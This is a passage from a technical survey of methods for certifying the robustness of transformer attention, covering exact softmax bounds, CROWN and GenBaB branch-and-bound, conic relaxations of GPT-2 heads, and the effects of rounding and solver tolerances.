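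If the tokens are sorted by $h_j$, some optimal vertex therefore has the first $m$ tokens at their upper limits and the rest at their lower limits. The algorithm can find this vertex without knowing $\lambda^*$ by trying every $m$ from 0 to $K$. Running totals make each candidate quick to evaluate, so sorting takes most of the time and the total is proportional to $K\log K$.

For example, let three tokens have $h=(0,1,4)$ and let each $y_j$ range from 1 to 2, which corresponds to scores between 0 and 0.69.

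| Tokens at the upper limit | $y$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) | 1.67 |
| 1 | (2, 1, 1) | 1.25 |
| 1 and 2 | (2, 2, 1) | 1.20 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (2, 2, 2) | 1.67 |

The exact minimum is 1.2, with attention weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Each weight can range from $1/(1+2+2)=0.2$ to $2/(2+1+1)=0.5$. A verifier that bounds each weight separately would combine weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 and get a lower value, 1.0. Requiring the weights to sum to one raises the second weight to 0.3 and the bound to 1.1. No scores in the box produce these weights either, because token 1 can have a weight of 0.5 only if the other two $y_j$ are both 1, which gives them weights of 0.25 each. If the rest of the margin were −1.15, the exact minimum would show that the model is robust by 0.05, but both looser bounds would leave the query undecided.

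With 16 tokens, sorting took 0.0004 seconds and checking all 65,536 vertices took 0.11 seconds. The results agreed to within rounding error. No sound method that uses only the $h_j$ and the score intervals can give a better lower bound, because some point in the box attains the minimum.

### Vertex-CROWN

In a robustness query the values also vary, and a network has many rows of attention. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi therefore combine their algorithm with CROWN, a verifier that propagates linear bounds through a network. CROWN provides the score intervals and a linear lower bound on the margin in terms of the attention block's output. Together with bounds on the values, this gives a lower bound on each $h_j$.

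The combined method, Vertex-CROWN, first replaces each $h_j$ with its lower bound, which cannot increase $F$ because attention weights are never negative. It then minimizes each row exactly and adds the minima to a lower bound on everything outside the attention. The sum is a lower bound on the margin.

The first tests used small classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST. Each classifier cuts the image into square patches, treats each patch as a token, and applies attention followed by a linear map. Every pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The percentages are shares of correctly classified test images.

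| Task | Tokens | $\varepsilon$ | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The rows for two digits and 16 tokens cover three trained networks with up to 1,000 images each. The 49-token row covers two networks and the ten-digit rows cover three, with up to 500 images per network. Leaving out misclassified images barely changes the certified shares for the two-digit networks, which are about 99% accurate, but the ten-digit networks are only 87.5% accurate, so their certified shares of all test images would be lower.

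At a radius of 0.03, the gain for 16 tokens is 57.5 percentage points. Resampling the three networks gives an interval from 39 to 67 points, so the gain depends heavily on the trained network. With ten digits, the verifier has to rule out nine other classes instead of one, and it certifies almost nothing at this radius.

### Complete attention blocks

A second set of tests added a residual connection and an MLP after the attention. For each rival class, the verifier computed the ordinary CROWN bound and the Vertex-CROWN bound and kept the larger. This is sound because both are lower bounds on the same margin.

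The main networks classify clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. They have four heads, token vectors of dimension 32 and an MLP of width 64. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi trained five of them and tested each on the first 100 evaluation images. Percentages here are shares of all the images, and misclassified images count as uncertified.

| $\varepsilon$ | CROWN | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
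| 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| 0.03 | 0.0% | 5.8% |

At a radius of 0.02, the number of certified images rises from 28 to 70 out of 500. The networks classified 358 of the 500 images correctly, and the certified share of those rises from 7.8% to 19.6%. These percentages are the figures to compare with the MNIST results.

The combined bound was tighter for only 31% of the correctly classified images at radius 0.01, compared with 99.7% at 0.02. Small radii produce narrow score intervals, over which a softmax relaxation has little error, so solving the row exactly gains little.

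The combined method is more precise than CROWN alone, but it took about ten times as long on a similar MNIST network (1.13 seconds per image versus 0.11). Sorting took an estimated 0.0002 seconds. About 90% of the time went into bounding the scores, the values and the effect of the MLP.

### Comparison with branch-and-bound

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also compared Vertex-CROWN with a branch-and-bound verifier on small attention blocks with four tokens, allowing branch-and-bound up to 600 seconds per instance.

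| Token dimension | $\varepsilon$ | Certified by Vertex-CROWN | Certified by branch-and-bound | Mean times (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.05 | 15 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 0.033 and 268 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 0.037 and 395 |

The speed difference is very large, but 24 instances per setting are too few to rank the methods by the number they certify. Branch-and-bound found no counterexamples. It returned "unknown" for 10 instances in the first setting and 15 in the second, and two more in each ended in errors. With more time or memory, it might have settled some of these. The methods could also be combined by using the exact row minimum in every branch-and-bound subproblem.

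### A fixed query

Vertex-CROWN treats a token's score and its value as if they could vary independently. This simplification is unnecessary when the query is fixed, because both $s_j$ and $h_j$ are linear in token $j$ and do not depend on any other token. Ataei uses this to compute the exact worst case of a softmax head whose keys and values both vary.

Suppose that each perturbed token $x_j$ can move within its own set, whatever the other tokens do. Since every term of the rearranged sum depends on only one token, the smallest possible sum is the sum of the smallest terms:

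$$G(\lambda)=\sum_{j\ \text{fixed}}e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)+\sum_{j\ \text{perturbed}}\ \min_{x_j}\,e^{s_j(x_j)}\bigl(h_j(x_j)-\lambda\bigr).$$

If $G(\lambda)$ is positive, $F$ is above $\lambda$ for every allowed input. If $G(\lambda)$ is negative, the tokens that attain the separate minima together form an input for which $F$ is below $\lambda$. $G$ is continuous and strictly decreasing, and it takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values, so it is zero at exactly one $\lambda$, which is the minimum of $F$.

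Bisection can find this root to any chosen accuracy. A yes-or-no query needs only one evaluation of $G$, because if the rest of the margin is a constant $b$, the model is robust exactly when $G(-b)>0$.

A token may have hundreds of coordinates, but it affects $G$ only through its score and its contribution $h_j$. Both are linear in the token, so a box of allowed tokens becomes a polygon in the plane of these two numbers. With 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2 small, the box has $2^{768}$ corners, but the polygon has at most 1,536. The token's term is smallest on the polygon's boundary, either at a corner or at one point per edge given by a formula. A ball of allowed tokens becomes a filled ellipse, and at most five points on its boundary need to be checked.

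### An example with two keys

Let the fixed query token have a score of 0 with itself and a contribution of 0.5. The perturbation moves the other token along a line. At position $t$, between −1 and 1, this token has a score of $t$ and a contribution of $t$. The margin is

$$F(t)=\frac{0.5+t\,e^t}{1+e^t},$$

and the function to solve is

$$G(\lambda)=0.5-\lambda+\min_{-1\le t\le 1}e^t(t-\lambda).$$

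The derivative of $e^t(t-\lambda)$ with respect to $t$ is $e^t(t-\lambda+1)$, which is zero at $t=\lambda-1$. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 2, this point is in the allowed range and the minimum is $-e^{\lambda-1}$. At $\lambda=0$ this gives $G(0)=0.5-0.368=0.132$, which already proves robustness. The exact minimum is the solution of

$$0.5-\lambda=e^{\lambda-1},$$

or about 0.095.

Werner Dinkelbach's 1967 method usually reaches the root in fewer steps than bisection. It starts from any input and sets $\lambda$ to that input's margin. It then finds the tokens that minimize the terms for this $\lambda$, computes their margin, and repeats with that margin as the new $\lambda$.

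| Step | $t$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.2500 |
| 1 | −0.7500 | 0.0990 |
| 2 | −0.9010 | 0.0953 |
| 3 | −0.9047 | 0.0953 |

Each margin belongs to a real input, so a negative one would be a counterexample.

A second moving token with the same scores and contributions adds another minimum to $G$, so $G(0)=0.5-2\times 0.368=-0.236$ and the model is not robust. Both minima are at $t=-1$, where the margin is −0.136. Because the tokens move independently, $G$ gains only one term per token, whereas a grid search with 100 positions per token would need 10,000 points for two tokens and a million for three.

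### Exact worst cases in GPT-2

Ataei applied the fixed-query algorithm to all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five prompts, four query positions and six radii, for a total of 17,280 problems. Every token except the query could move within a ball around its normalized vector, with a radius proportional to the vector's length. The median problem took 0.13 seconds. In a separate test with eight-dimensional tokens, the time grew from 0.11 seconds for ten keys to 115 seconds for ten thousand.

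The exact values show how loose other methods are. For 2,880 problems at one query position, a local search from several starting points came very close to the exact worst case every time, so any gap between a certificate and the best attack came from the certificate. Ataei's conic certificate overestimated the worst case by a median of 0.4% of the output's range when the radius was 0.2% of each token's length, and by a median of 4.8% when the radius was 2%.

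A fixed query is a realistic assumption when a model reads its answer from one position and an attacker can change only the tokens at other positions. If the attacker can also change the token at the answer position, the earlier NP-hardness result for boxes applies.

### Lists of allowed tokens

Text perturbations often replace words instead of moving their vectors slightly. A verification query might allow every word to be replaced by one of its synonyms. If each of 20 positions has ten candidates, there are $10^{20}$ possible sentences, but a verifier can find the worst case of a single head without enumerating them.

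When the query is fixed, the smallest term for each position is the smallest number in a short list. The following example has one fixed token and two positions with one synonym each, and tests whether the margin can fall below zero.

| Position | Token | $e^{s}$ | $h$ | $e^{s}h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the query | Original | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Original | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Synonym | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
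| 3 | Original | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Synonym | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The smallest terms are 0.4, 0.6 and −0.6. Their sum is 0.4, which is positive, so the model gives the same answer for all four sentences. The sentence with both synonyms has this sum and a margin of $0.4/6\approx 0.067$.

If the query position also has a list, the verifier repeats the calculation for each candidate on it, because choosing a candidate fixes the query. In the example with 20 positions, each of the ten choices leaves 190 candidates at the other positions. Including the query token itself, that makes 191 scores per choice and 1,910 in total. Thirty bisection steps for each choice would evaluate fewer than 60,000 terms altogether. Ataei concludes that discrete choices do not by themselves make the problem hard.

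The shortcut does not extend to two heads, whose fractions have different denominators. That is the case Feng and Stiller proved co-NP-complete.

For some very small models, solving one head is enough to verify the whole network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies transformers with one layer, one head and no MLP that find the largest number in a short sequence and give their answer at the last position. Once the last token is fixed, the difference between two class scores is a constant plus one attention-weighted sum, so the list algorithm could answer a robustness query exactly. With a vocabulary of 64 and four positions, there are about 17 million sequences, but the algorithm would need only 12,352 attention scores. That is 193 for each of the 64 possible last tokens, with 64 for each of the other three positions and one for the last token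 itself.

### Why exact parts do not make an exact whole

Vertex-CROWN solves each softmax row exactly, but its lower bounds for the whole network can still be too low because each row's problem leaves out information about the rest of the network.

The score box discards correlations among the scores. If the three scores in the example with $h=(0,1,4)$ always shifted by the same amount, the weights would not change and $F$ would stay at 1.67, but the exact minimum over the box would still be 1.2.

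Bounding the differences between scores preserves this information, because a change common to two scores cancels. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes such bounds for scores that are quadratic in the perturbation, using a local search from several starting points to find the smallest and largest differences. For nonconvex functions, this search can miss the true extremes, which would make the interval too narrow to support a proof.

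Separate intervals also discard the dependence between scores and values. In the two-key example, the moving token's contribution is low only when its score is also low, so the token receives little attention when its contribution is lowest. Vertex-Softmax would combine the lowest contribution, −1, with the highest score, 1, and return −0.597 instead of the true minimum of 0.095.

Ataei uses a similar example to show that a better formula for the same intervals could not close this gap. Suppose the token moved in a square instead of along a line, with one coordinate setting its score and the other its contribution. The intervals would be the same, but the combination of −1 and 1 would be a possible input, with a margin of −0.597. A method that receives only the intervals cannot distinguish the two models, so it must return a bound of at most −0.597 for both.

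A verifier also loses exactness when it adds the minima of several rows. Suppose one row contributes $\sigma(t)$ to the margin and another contributes $\sigma(-t)$, with $t$ between −1 and 1. The minimum of each is 0.269, so the minima sum to 0.538, although the true total is always 1. The lane departure model has the same structure. When only the last time step varies, the other nine rows in the first layer have fixed queries, so the fixed-query algorithm could minimize each exactly. But all nine depend on the same perturbed time step, and the perturbation that is worst for one row may not be worst for another.

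Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured these losses on tiny artificial networks by comparing the bounds with a dense grid of inputs. For a single row, the final bound was 0.205 too low, with 0.048 due to the score box and 0.157 due to the value bounds. For two rows with a residual connection, the total was 0.379, of which 0.151 came from minimizing the rows separately. In a third network, with ReLUs after the attention, relaxing the ReLUs caused the whole gap of 0.625. This loss occurs because the effect of an attention output on the margin depends on which ReLUs are active, so the true $h_j$ vary with the input and the verifier has to replace them with bounds.

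The conditions that make the exact algorithms possible no longer hold after the first attention layer. Each token's vector then depends on all the perturbed tokens it attended to, so the queries in the second layer vary even at a position that the attacker cannot change. The keys also no longer vary independently, so the minimum of the sum in $G$ is no longer the sum of the separate minima. Token lists also grow. A position with ten candidates has ten possible vectors before the first layer, but in the 20-word example it may have as many as $10^{20}$ before the second.

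A verifier could enclose each token's possible vectors in a separate box before the second layer. The resulting lower bound would be valid but loose, as in interval arithmetic. Splitting the original neighborhood into smaller parts tightens the bound.

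## Branch-and-bound with linear relaxations on softmax transformers

Even at its fastest setting, Gurobi took an average of 223 seconds per input for the small sparsemax transformer. Specialized verifiers use a different method that also works for ordinary softmax attention. They first compute a lower bound on the margin, then split the problem into parts only if that bound is negative. Computing each bound takes little more than matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many parts at once.

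### Linear bounds through a dot product

Linear bound propagation works backward from the margin. At each step, the verifier replaces the output of one operation with a linear bound in that operation's inputs. If the output has a positive coefficient in the current expression, the verifier uses a lower bound, and if the coefficient is negative, it uses an upper bound. The expression therefore always stays below the margin $m$. When only the input $x$ is left, the smallest value over an $\ell_\infty$ ball follows from a formula:

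$$m(x)\ \ge\ Ax+c\ \ge\ Ax_0+c-\varepsilon\|A\|_1.$$

To choose the linear bounds, the verifier needs the range of each operation's inputs. It computes these ranges by treating each intermediate value as if it were the network's output and running the same procedure on it.

As an example, take a head with two tokens. The first has a score of $s=qk$ and a value of 1, and the second has a score and a value of 0, so the head's output is the first token's weight, $a=\sigma(s)$. The perturbation changes the query and the key separately, with $q=1+x_1$, $k=1+x_2$ and both $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −0.5 and 0.5. A residual connection also carries the input forward, and the margin is

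$$m=a-0.15\,(x_1+x_2)-0.66.$$

The score lies between 0.25 and 2.25. The sigmoid is concave on this range, so its chord lies below it and gives $a\ge 0.519+0.171s$. The score has a positive coefficient, so the verifier replaces it with a lower plane. One of the two lower planes in the McCormick envelope is $s\ge 0.75+0.5(x_1+x_2)$. Substituting both bounds gives

$$m\ \ge\ -0.012-0.064\,(x_1+x_2),$$

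which is smallest at $x_1=x_2=0.5$, where it equals −0.077.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.248 |
| Linear bounds, first plane | −0.077 |
| Linear bounds, second plane | −0.119 |
| Linear bounds, best average of the planes | −0.012 |
| The same after splitting the query at 1 | 0.003 |
| True minimum | 0.019 |

Interval arithmetic does worst because it combines the lowest attention weight, which requires negative $x_1$ and $x_2$, with the lowest residual term, which requires positive values. Linear bounds keep both terms as functions of the same input, so the two terms partly cancel.

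The choice of plane also affects the bound on the margin. The envelope's other lower plane is $s\ge 0.75+1.5(x_1+x_2)$. Any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also valid, and weights of about 62% on the first plane and 38% on the second make the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ zero. Both planes and all their weighted averages leave the same average gap below the product. Shi, Zhang and colleagues used this average gap in 2020 to select a single plane, but planes with equal average gaps can give very different bounds on the margin, as they do here.

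*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the verifier adjust the planes to each robustness query. One of its two methods takes a weighted average of the McCormick planes and optimizes the weights. The branch-and-bound verifier GenBaB (Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same averages.

The other method starts from a curved bound. Let $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ be the midpoints of the two ranges and $h_q$ and $h_k$ their half-widths. Then

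$$qk\ \ge\ qk+\frac{h_k}{2h_q}(q-\bar q)^2+\frac{h_q}{2h_k}(k-\bar k)^2-h_qh_k,$$

because each of the two squared terms is at most $h_qh_k/2$. The right-hand side is a convex function, so every plane that touches it from below is a valid lower bound on the product. The verifier can move the point of contact to wherever the bound on the margin is best. The average gap of the curved bound is $\tfrac23h_qh_k$, compared with $h_qh_k$ for the best planes.

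Huang and colleagues report that their approach verified 85% of the instances that existing methods could not. Their baseline for products was the fixed plane from 2020, so this figure does not measure an improvement over GenBaB.

### Linear bounds through softmax

With two tokens, softmax depends on a single score difference, and one chord is enough in the example. With more tokens, verifiers can divide the calculation into two steps:

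$$g=1+\sum_{l\ne j}e^{\,s_l-s_j},\qquad a_j=\frac1g.$$

A verifier can use chords and tangents to bound the exponentials, and therefore $g$, by linear functions of the scores, and to bound $1/g$ by linear functions of $g$. Substituting the first bounds into the second gives linear bounds on $1/g$ in terms of the scores.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues introduced bounds of this kind for transformers in 2020. A year later, Bonaert and colleagues published the verifier DeepT, which represents intermediate values as a zonotope, a set in which every value is a center plus fixed multiples of shared noise variables. DeepT used the reciprocal form, which avoided a multiplication that the 2020 method needed, and required the weights to sum to one. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepT was notably more efficient than the 2020 method but did not achieve better verification results.

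Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, showed that linearizing twice loses precision. They derive a curved bound on the whole softmax, then linearize it once by taking a tangent plane. This works if the upper bound is concave and the lower bound is convex, because the tangent planes then lie above the upper bound and below the lower bound everywhere.

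They derive one set of curved bounds from the two steps above and another from the log-sum-exp form. In this form, the logarithm of a weight is a concave function of the scores. Exponentiating the logarithm recovers the weight, and replacing the exponential with a chord above it gives a concave upper bound.

The effect appears with two tokens whose scores differ by at most 2. When the scores are equal, the true weight is 0.5 and the methods give the following bounds.

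| Bounds | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear at each step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curved, from the reciprocal form | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Curved, from the log-sum-exp form | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The older linear upper bound is worse here than the constant 0.881, the largest weight possible. A plane tangent to a curved bound at this point equals the bound there, so the last two rows also apply after linearization. In simulations, some with many tokens, Wei and colleagues found that the log-sum-exp upper bound was consistently about twice as tight as the one from the reciprocal form. They prove that it is never looser, but they prove the same for the lower bounds only with two tokens.

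On a medium-sized attention network for handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 5/256, the older linear bounds certified 30.0% of 500 test images and the best new ones certified 71.6%. For a sentiment classifier of movie reviews, with changes of up to 0.1 in each embedding coordinate, the certified share rose only from 45.0% to 47.2%. No version was best everywhere. On the digit networks, applying all four versions to each image certified 2,628 of 4,500 cases, compared with 2,572 for the best version alone.

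GaLileo (Zhang et al., 2024) also tightens the linear bounds on softmax. Huang et al. describe such bounds as complementary to their own work on products, since a verifier could use both.

### How GenBaB splits a network

Better relaxations cannot settle every query, because bounding a curved function with one plane above and one below always leaves a gap. GenBaB therefore adds branch-and-bound. Each subproblem specifies ranges for the network's intermediate values, and each split divides one range in two.

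In the two-token example, splitting the query at 1 gives one part with $q$ between 0.5 and 1 and another with $q$ between 1 and 1.5. With the best averages of the planes, the bounds for these two parts are 0.004 and 0.003. Both are positive, so one split is enough to verify the example.

A transformer offers thousands of ranges to split, and bounding the entire network again to test each one would take too long. GenBaB instead estimates the benefit of each split. For each candidate value, it recomputes the linear bounds of only the operations that use the value directly, which gives an expression for the margin in terms of the candidate. It then substitutes the linear bounds on the candidate in terms of the network's input that it saved during the first pass, so the estimate skips all the layers in between. An older method for ReLU networks stopped before this substitution and ignored the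 remaining linear term.

GenBaB also needs a split point. The obvious choice for a ReLU is zero, and for a single product it is the midpoint, because the volume between the product's upper and lower planes is proportional to the square of each input range's width. An exponential is better split to the right of the midpoint, because the curve is steeper there. On the range from 0 to 4, splitting at the midpoint leaves an area of 16.8 between the curve and its two chords, while splitting at 2.6 leaves 12.8.

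GenBaB's precomputed table of split points covers ranges between −5 and 5. If a value feeds several operations, GenBaB chooses the point that minimizes the sum of their gaps. Preparing the table took about 12 minutes for a vision transformer, but the same table can be used for every image. If the table has no valid entry for a range, GenBaB splits the range in the middle.

After a split, the new range tightens the linear bounds of the operations that use the value. The split also excludes some inputs. In the example, the query depends on one input coordinate, so restricting the query directly restricts the input. In later layers, an intermediate value $z$ depends on the whole input in a complicated way. Suppose that one part contains the inputs with $z\le p$. For any number $\beta\ge 0$, these inputs satisfy

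$$m\ \ge\ m+\beta\,(z-p),$$

because $z-p$ is not positive. The verifier can bound the right-hand side over the whole ball and choose the $\beta$ that gives the highest bound. For inputs outside the part, the added term is positive, which makes it harder for them to determine the minimum. To save time, GenBaB keeps the earlier ranges for all values that it has not split.

Shi and colleagues tested how much each choice contributes, using a GELU network with four layers of 100 units and 100 difficult images they selected. Without splitting, α,β-CROWN verified 44 images. A simple search that split every range in the middle verified 64, adding the new estimate raised this to 74, and adding the table of split points raised it to 82.

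### Results on vision transformers

Shi and colleagues then tested GenBaB on four vision transformers for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The transformers have one or two layers and three or six heads per layer, with ReLUs in their MLPs. Each color value could change by up to 1/255, and GenBaB had 300 seconds per image on a single graphics card.

The tests include only images that plain linear bound propagation could not verify and for which a gradient attack found no counterexample. Shi and colleagues kept at most 100 such images per model. The table gives the number verified.

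| Layers | Heads | Images | DeepT | Without splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 | 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 | 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

In total, GenBaB verified 242 of the 300 images, compared with 22 without splitting. Neither the attack nor the verifier settled the other 58. DeepT's numbers are low partly because the selection removed the images that a similar method without splitting could already verify.

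Nearly all of the improvement comes from splitting ReLUs, which alone verified 235 images. Also splitting the products, exponentials and other nonlinear operations added only seven. At such a small radius, the ranges inside the attention layers may be narrow enough that their relaxations are already fairly tight. Shi and colleagues trained these models to resist attacks, and they note that without such training, verification is possible only at much smaller radii.

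The digit networks of Wei and colleagues, which have one attention layer, allow a comparison of several generations of methods. Each pixel could change by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Results are counts out of 500 images.

| Method | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older linear softmax bounds | 339 | 150 | 65 |
| Log-sum-exp bounds | 406 | 358 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN without splitting | 444 | 388 | 176 |
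| GenBaB | 450 | 455 | 232 |
| No counterexample found by attack | 463 | 479 | 482 |

GenBaB comes close to the maximum on the small and medium networks but leaves 250 images undecided on the large one. The log-sum-exp bounds did better than α,β-CROWN on the large network when neither used splitting, which suggests that combining tighter softmax bounds with branch-and-bound could still help.

GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition in 2023 and 2024. The competition's transformer benchmark uses the same radius as the CIFAR-10 tests but a shorter time limit. The search also works on other nonlinear problems. On a 2023 competition benchmark about power grids, GenBaB verified 22 of 23 instances, compared with only 16 without splitting. An attack found a counterexample for the remaining instance.

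### Which queries the search can settle

Shi and colleagues do not prove that GenBaB is complete. An idealized version would settle every query whose minimum margin $\gamma^*$ is positive because, as with spatial branching on products, the relaxation errors shrink with the ranges until they are smaller than $\gamma^*$.

This argument holds only if the search eventually splits every range that still causes a significant error and chooses the multipliers $\beta$ well. If the multipliers are poorly chosen, the bound for one part could still be negative because of inputs that belong to another. A practical verifier with a time limit guarantees neither condition.

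If $\gamma^*$ is zero, the search can run forever. If $\gamma^*$ is negative, splitting cannot produce a proof, so the search needs a counterexample to stop. In the experiments, the attack that runs beforehand looks for one. A timeout can therefore mean that the model is robust but hard to verify, or that it has a counterexample the attack missed.

### A relaxation that covers a whole head

GenBaB reduces the errors of individual operations by splitting. Ataei instead relaxes all the operations of one attention head together, which avoids adding up worst cases that no single input can produce together.

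Treating coordinates separately can make the bounds for layer normalization much looser. Suppose a token has $d$ coordinates and can move by a Euclidean distance of up to $\rho$. The quadratic term in the resulting change in its variance is at most $\rho^2/d$. A method that treats each coordinate separately has to assume that every coordinate might use almost the whole distance at once, so its bound is $(d-1)\rho^2/d$. For GPT-2 small, with $d=768$, this is 767 times the joint bound.

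Ataei's relaxation collects the token perturbations and the attention weights in one vector $\xi$. It then introduces a matrix $Y$ whose entries stand for all the products of two coordinates of $\xi$, and requires that

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&\xi^\top\\ \xi&Y\end{pmatrix}$$

be positive semidefinite, which means that $v^\top Xv\ge 0$ for every vector $v$. For a real input, $Y=\xi\xi^\top$ and the condition holds. The relaxation also admits other matrices, but they form a convex set that a solver can search efficiently.

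The attention scores, which are products of queries and keys, and the head's output, which is a product of weights and values, are both linear in the entries of $X$. A limit on how far a token can move becomes a limit on the sum of its squared coordinates, so the coordinates cannot all move the full distance at once. The relaxation writes softmax in log-sum-exp form, with exact lower bounds on the exponentials and secants as upper bounds. The result is a conic program, which is convex and can be solved without integer variables or branching.

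Let $h_j$ again be the amount that token $j$ would contribute if it received all the attention. Ataei proves that the relaxation overestimates the head's largest output by at most

$$S+\eta R+\frac12\sum_j\bigl(a_j^{\mathrm{hi}}-a_j^{\mathrm{lo}}\bigr)\nu_j.$$

Here $S$ measures the slack of the secants, weighted by how much it can affect the output. $\eta$ bounds the part of a score that is the product of a change in the query and a change in the key, and $R$ is half the range of the contributions $h_j$. The last term multiplies the range of each weight by $\nu_j$, the largest change in that token's contribution.

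Each of the three terms shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius. The secant error depends on the square of a width, $\eta$ comes from a product of two changes, and the last term multiplies two quantities that are each proportional to the radius. The output changes roughly in proportion to the radius, so halving a small radius halves the error as a share of the output's range. Ataei constructs heads for which the error shrinks no faster than this, so no guarantee of a higher order is possible for this relaxation.

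A simpler method, which bounds the weights and the values separately, improves much less as the radius shrinks. Ataei perturbed all the tokens and measured the median error as a percentage of the output's range. When the radius fell from 0.2% to 0.1% of each token's length, the simpler method's error fell from 21.3% to 20.5%, while the conic relaxation's fell from 1.9% to 0.9%.

### Results on the heads of GPT-2

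To compare with linear bound propagation, Ataei used all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the first five tokens of five short texts. The perturbation changes the normalized tokens that each head takes as input. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the output's range and the perturbation radius as a percentage of each token's length. Optimized CROWN (α-CROWN) adjusts its linear bounds to each problem.

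| Tokens that can move | Radius | CROWN | Optimized CROWN | Conic relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except the query | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| All except the query | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| All | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| All | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

Ataei measured the errors against exact worst cases when the query was fixed, and against the worst input found by a local search when the query could also move. In the second case, the true errors may be somewhat smaller. The conic relaxation was tighter in all 5,760 problems, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Both versions of CROWN also improve quickly as the radius shrinks, but their errors start out much larger.

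The conic relaxation is more precise than CROWN but much slower. With a moving query, it took a median of 22 seconds per problem, while CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. A branch-and-bound verifier could compute more than a thousand CROWN bounds in 22 seconds. Ataei's comparison allows each method only one bound per problem, so it does not show which approach would be more precise with equal time. The conic program also grows quickly with the length of the text, and its median time was 115 seconds for nine tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen.

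Splitting helps here too. At a radius of 1%, Ataei divided the ranges of the attention scores and solved up to 24 conic programs per head. On one text, this reduced the median gap between the bound and the worst input found from 8.7% of the output's range to 2.0%. As in GenBaB, the choice of split mattered. On half of the heads, splitting the score with the most slack in its secant left a median gap of 2.9%, while estimating the error bound after each possible split and choosing the best left 1.3%.

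Each of these certificates covers a single attention head in GPT-2 and bounds how far the head's output can move in one direction when the tokens it reads change. It does not cover the layer normalization before the head, the MLPs or the later layers, and it does not show whether the model's next word stays the same. A robustness proof for the whole model would have to follow a change in the input through all 12 layers.

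Linear bound propagation can handle many layers, but its errors accumulate. Ataei tested this on the part of a GPT-2 block's response that remains after subtracting its linear approximation. In theory, any method that treats one operation at a time will overestimate this remainder, by a factor of about 140 in the median case. At radii of up to 0.1%, CROWN's bounds were between 1.3 and 2.3 times larger than predicted. Ataei proposes extending the conic approach from single heads to several layers as a next step.

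## From the solver's answer to the deployed model: rounding, tolerances and scope

An exact verifier proves a statement about a mathematical description of a network. That description assumes numbers with unlimited precision, but the deployed network and the verifier both round almost every result. The description also fixes which inputs can vary and by how much, and the real system may receive inputs outside those limits.

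### Two places where rounding matters

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits. Three formats are common in machine learning.

| Format | Significant bits | Largest relative error of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 53 | $1.1\times10^{-16}$ |
| Single precision | 24 | $6\times10^{-8}$ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.004 |

Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In double precision, adding 1 to $10^{17}$ and then subtracting $10^{17}$ gives 0, because the 1 is rounded away. Canceling the two large numbers first gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many threads, and the split can differ between devices and software libraries. The same weights can therefore define slightly different functions on different machines.

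Attention can be sensitive to low precision. Near 10, bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, so scores of 10 and 10.03 both round to 10. The two tokens then receive equal weights instead of 0.4925 and 0.5075.

Rounding inside the verifier can lead to a false conclusion about the real-number network's robustness. Even if that conclusion is correct, rounding in the deployed network can change its prediction. For example, a minimum margin of $10^{-9}$ proves robustness in real arithmetic, but a rounding error of $10^{-6}$ in the deployed scores could reverse the margin's sign.

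### Solver tolerances

Mixed-integer solvers deliberately accept small violations of the constraints. Gurobi's usual defaults are as follows.

| Tolerance | Default | What the solver accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | $10^{-6}$ | A constraint that fails by up to this amount |
| Integrality | $10^{-5}$ | A binary variable this far from 0 or 1 |
| Relative optimality gap | $10^{-4}$ | A best solution within 0.01% of the proven bound |

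The optimality gap causes little trouble if a proof relies on the solver's lower bound rather than the smallest margin found. If that margin is 0.05, the true minimum could be as low as 0.049995.

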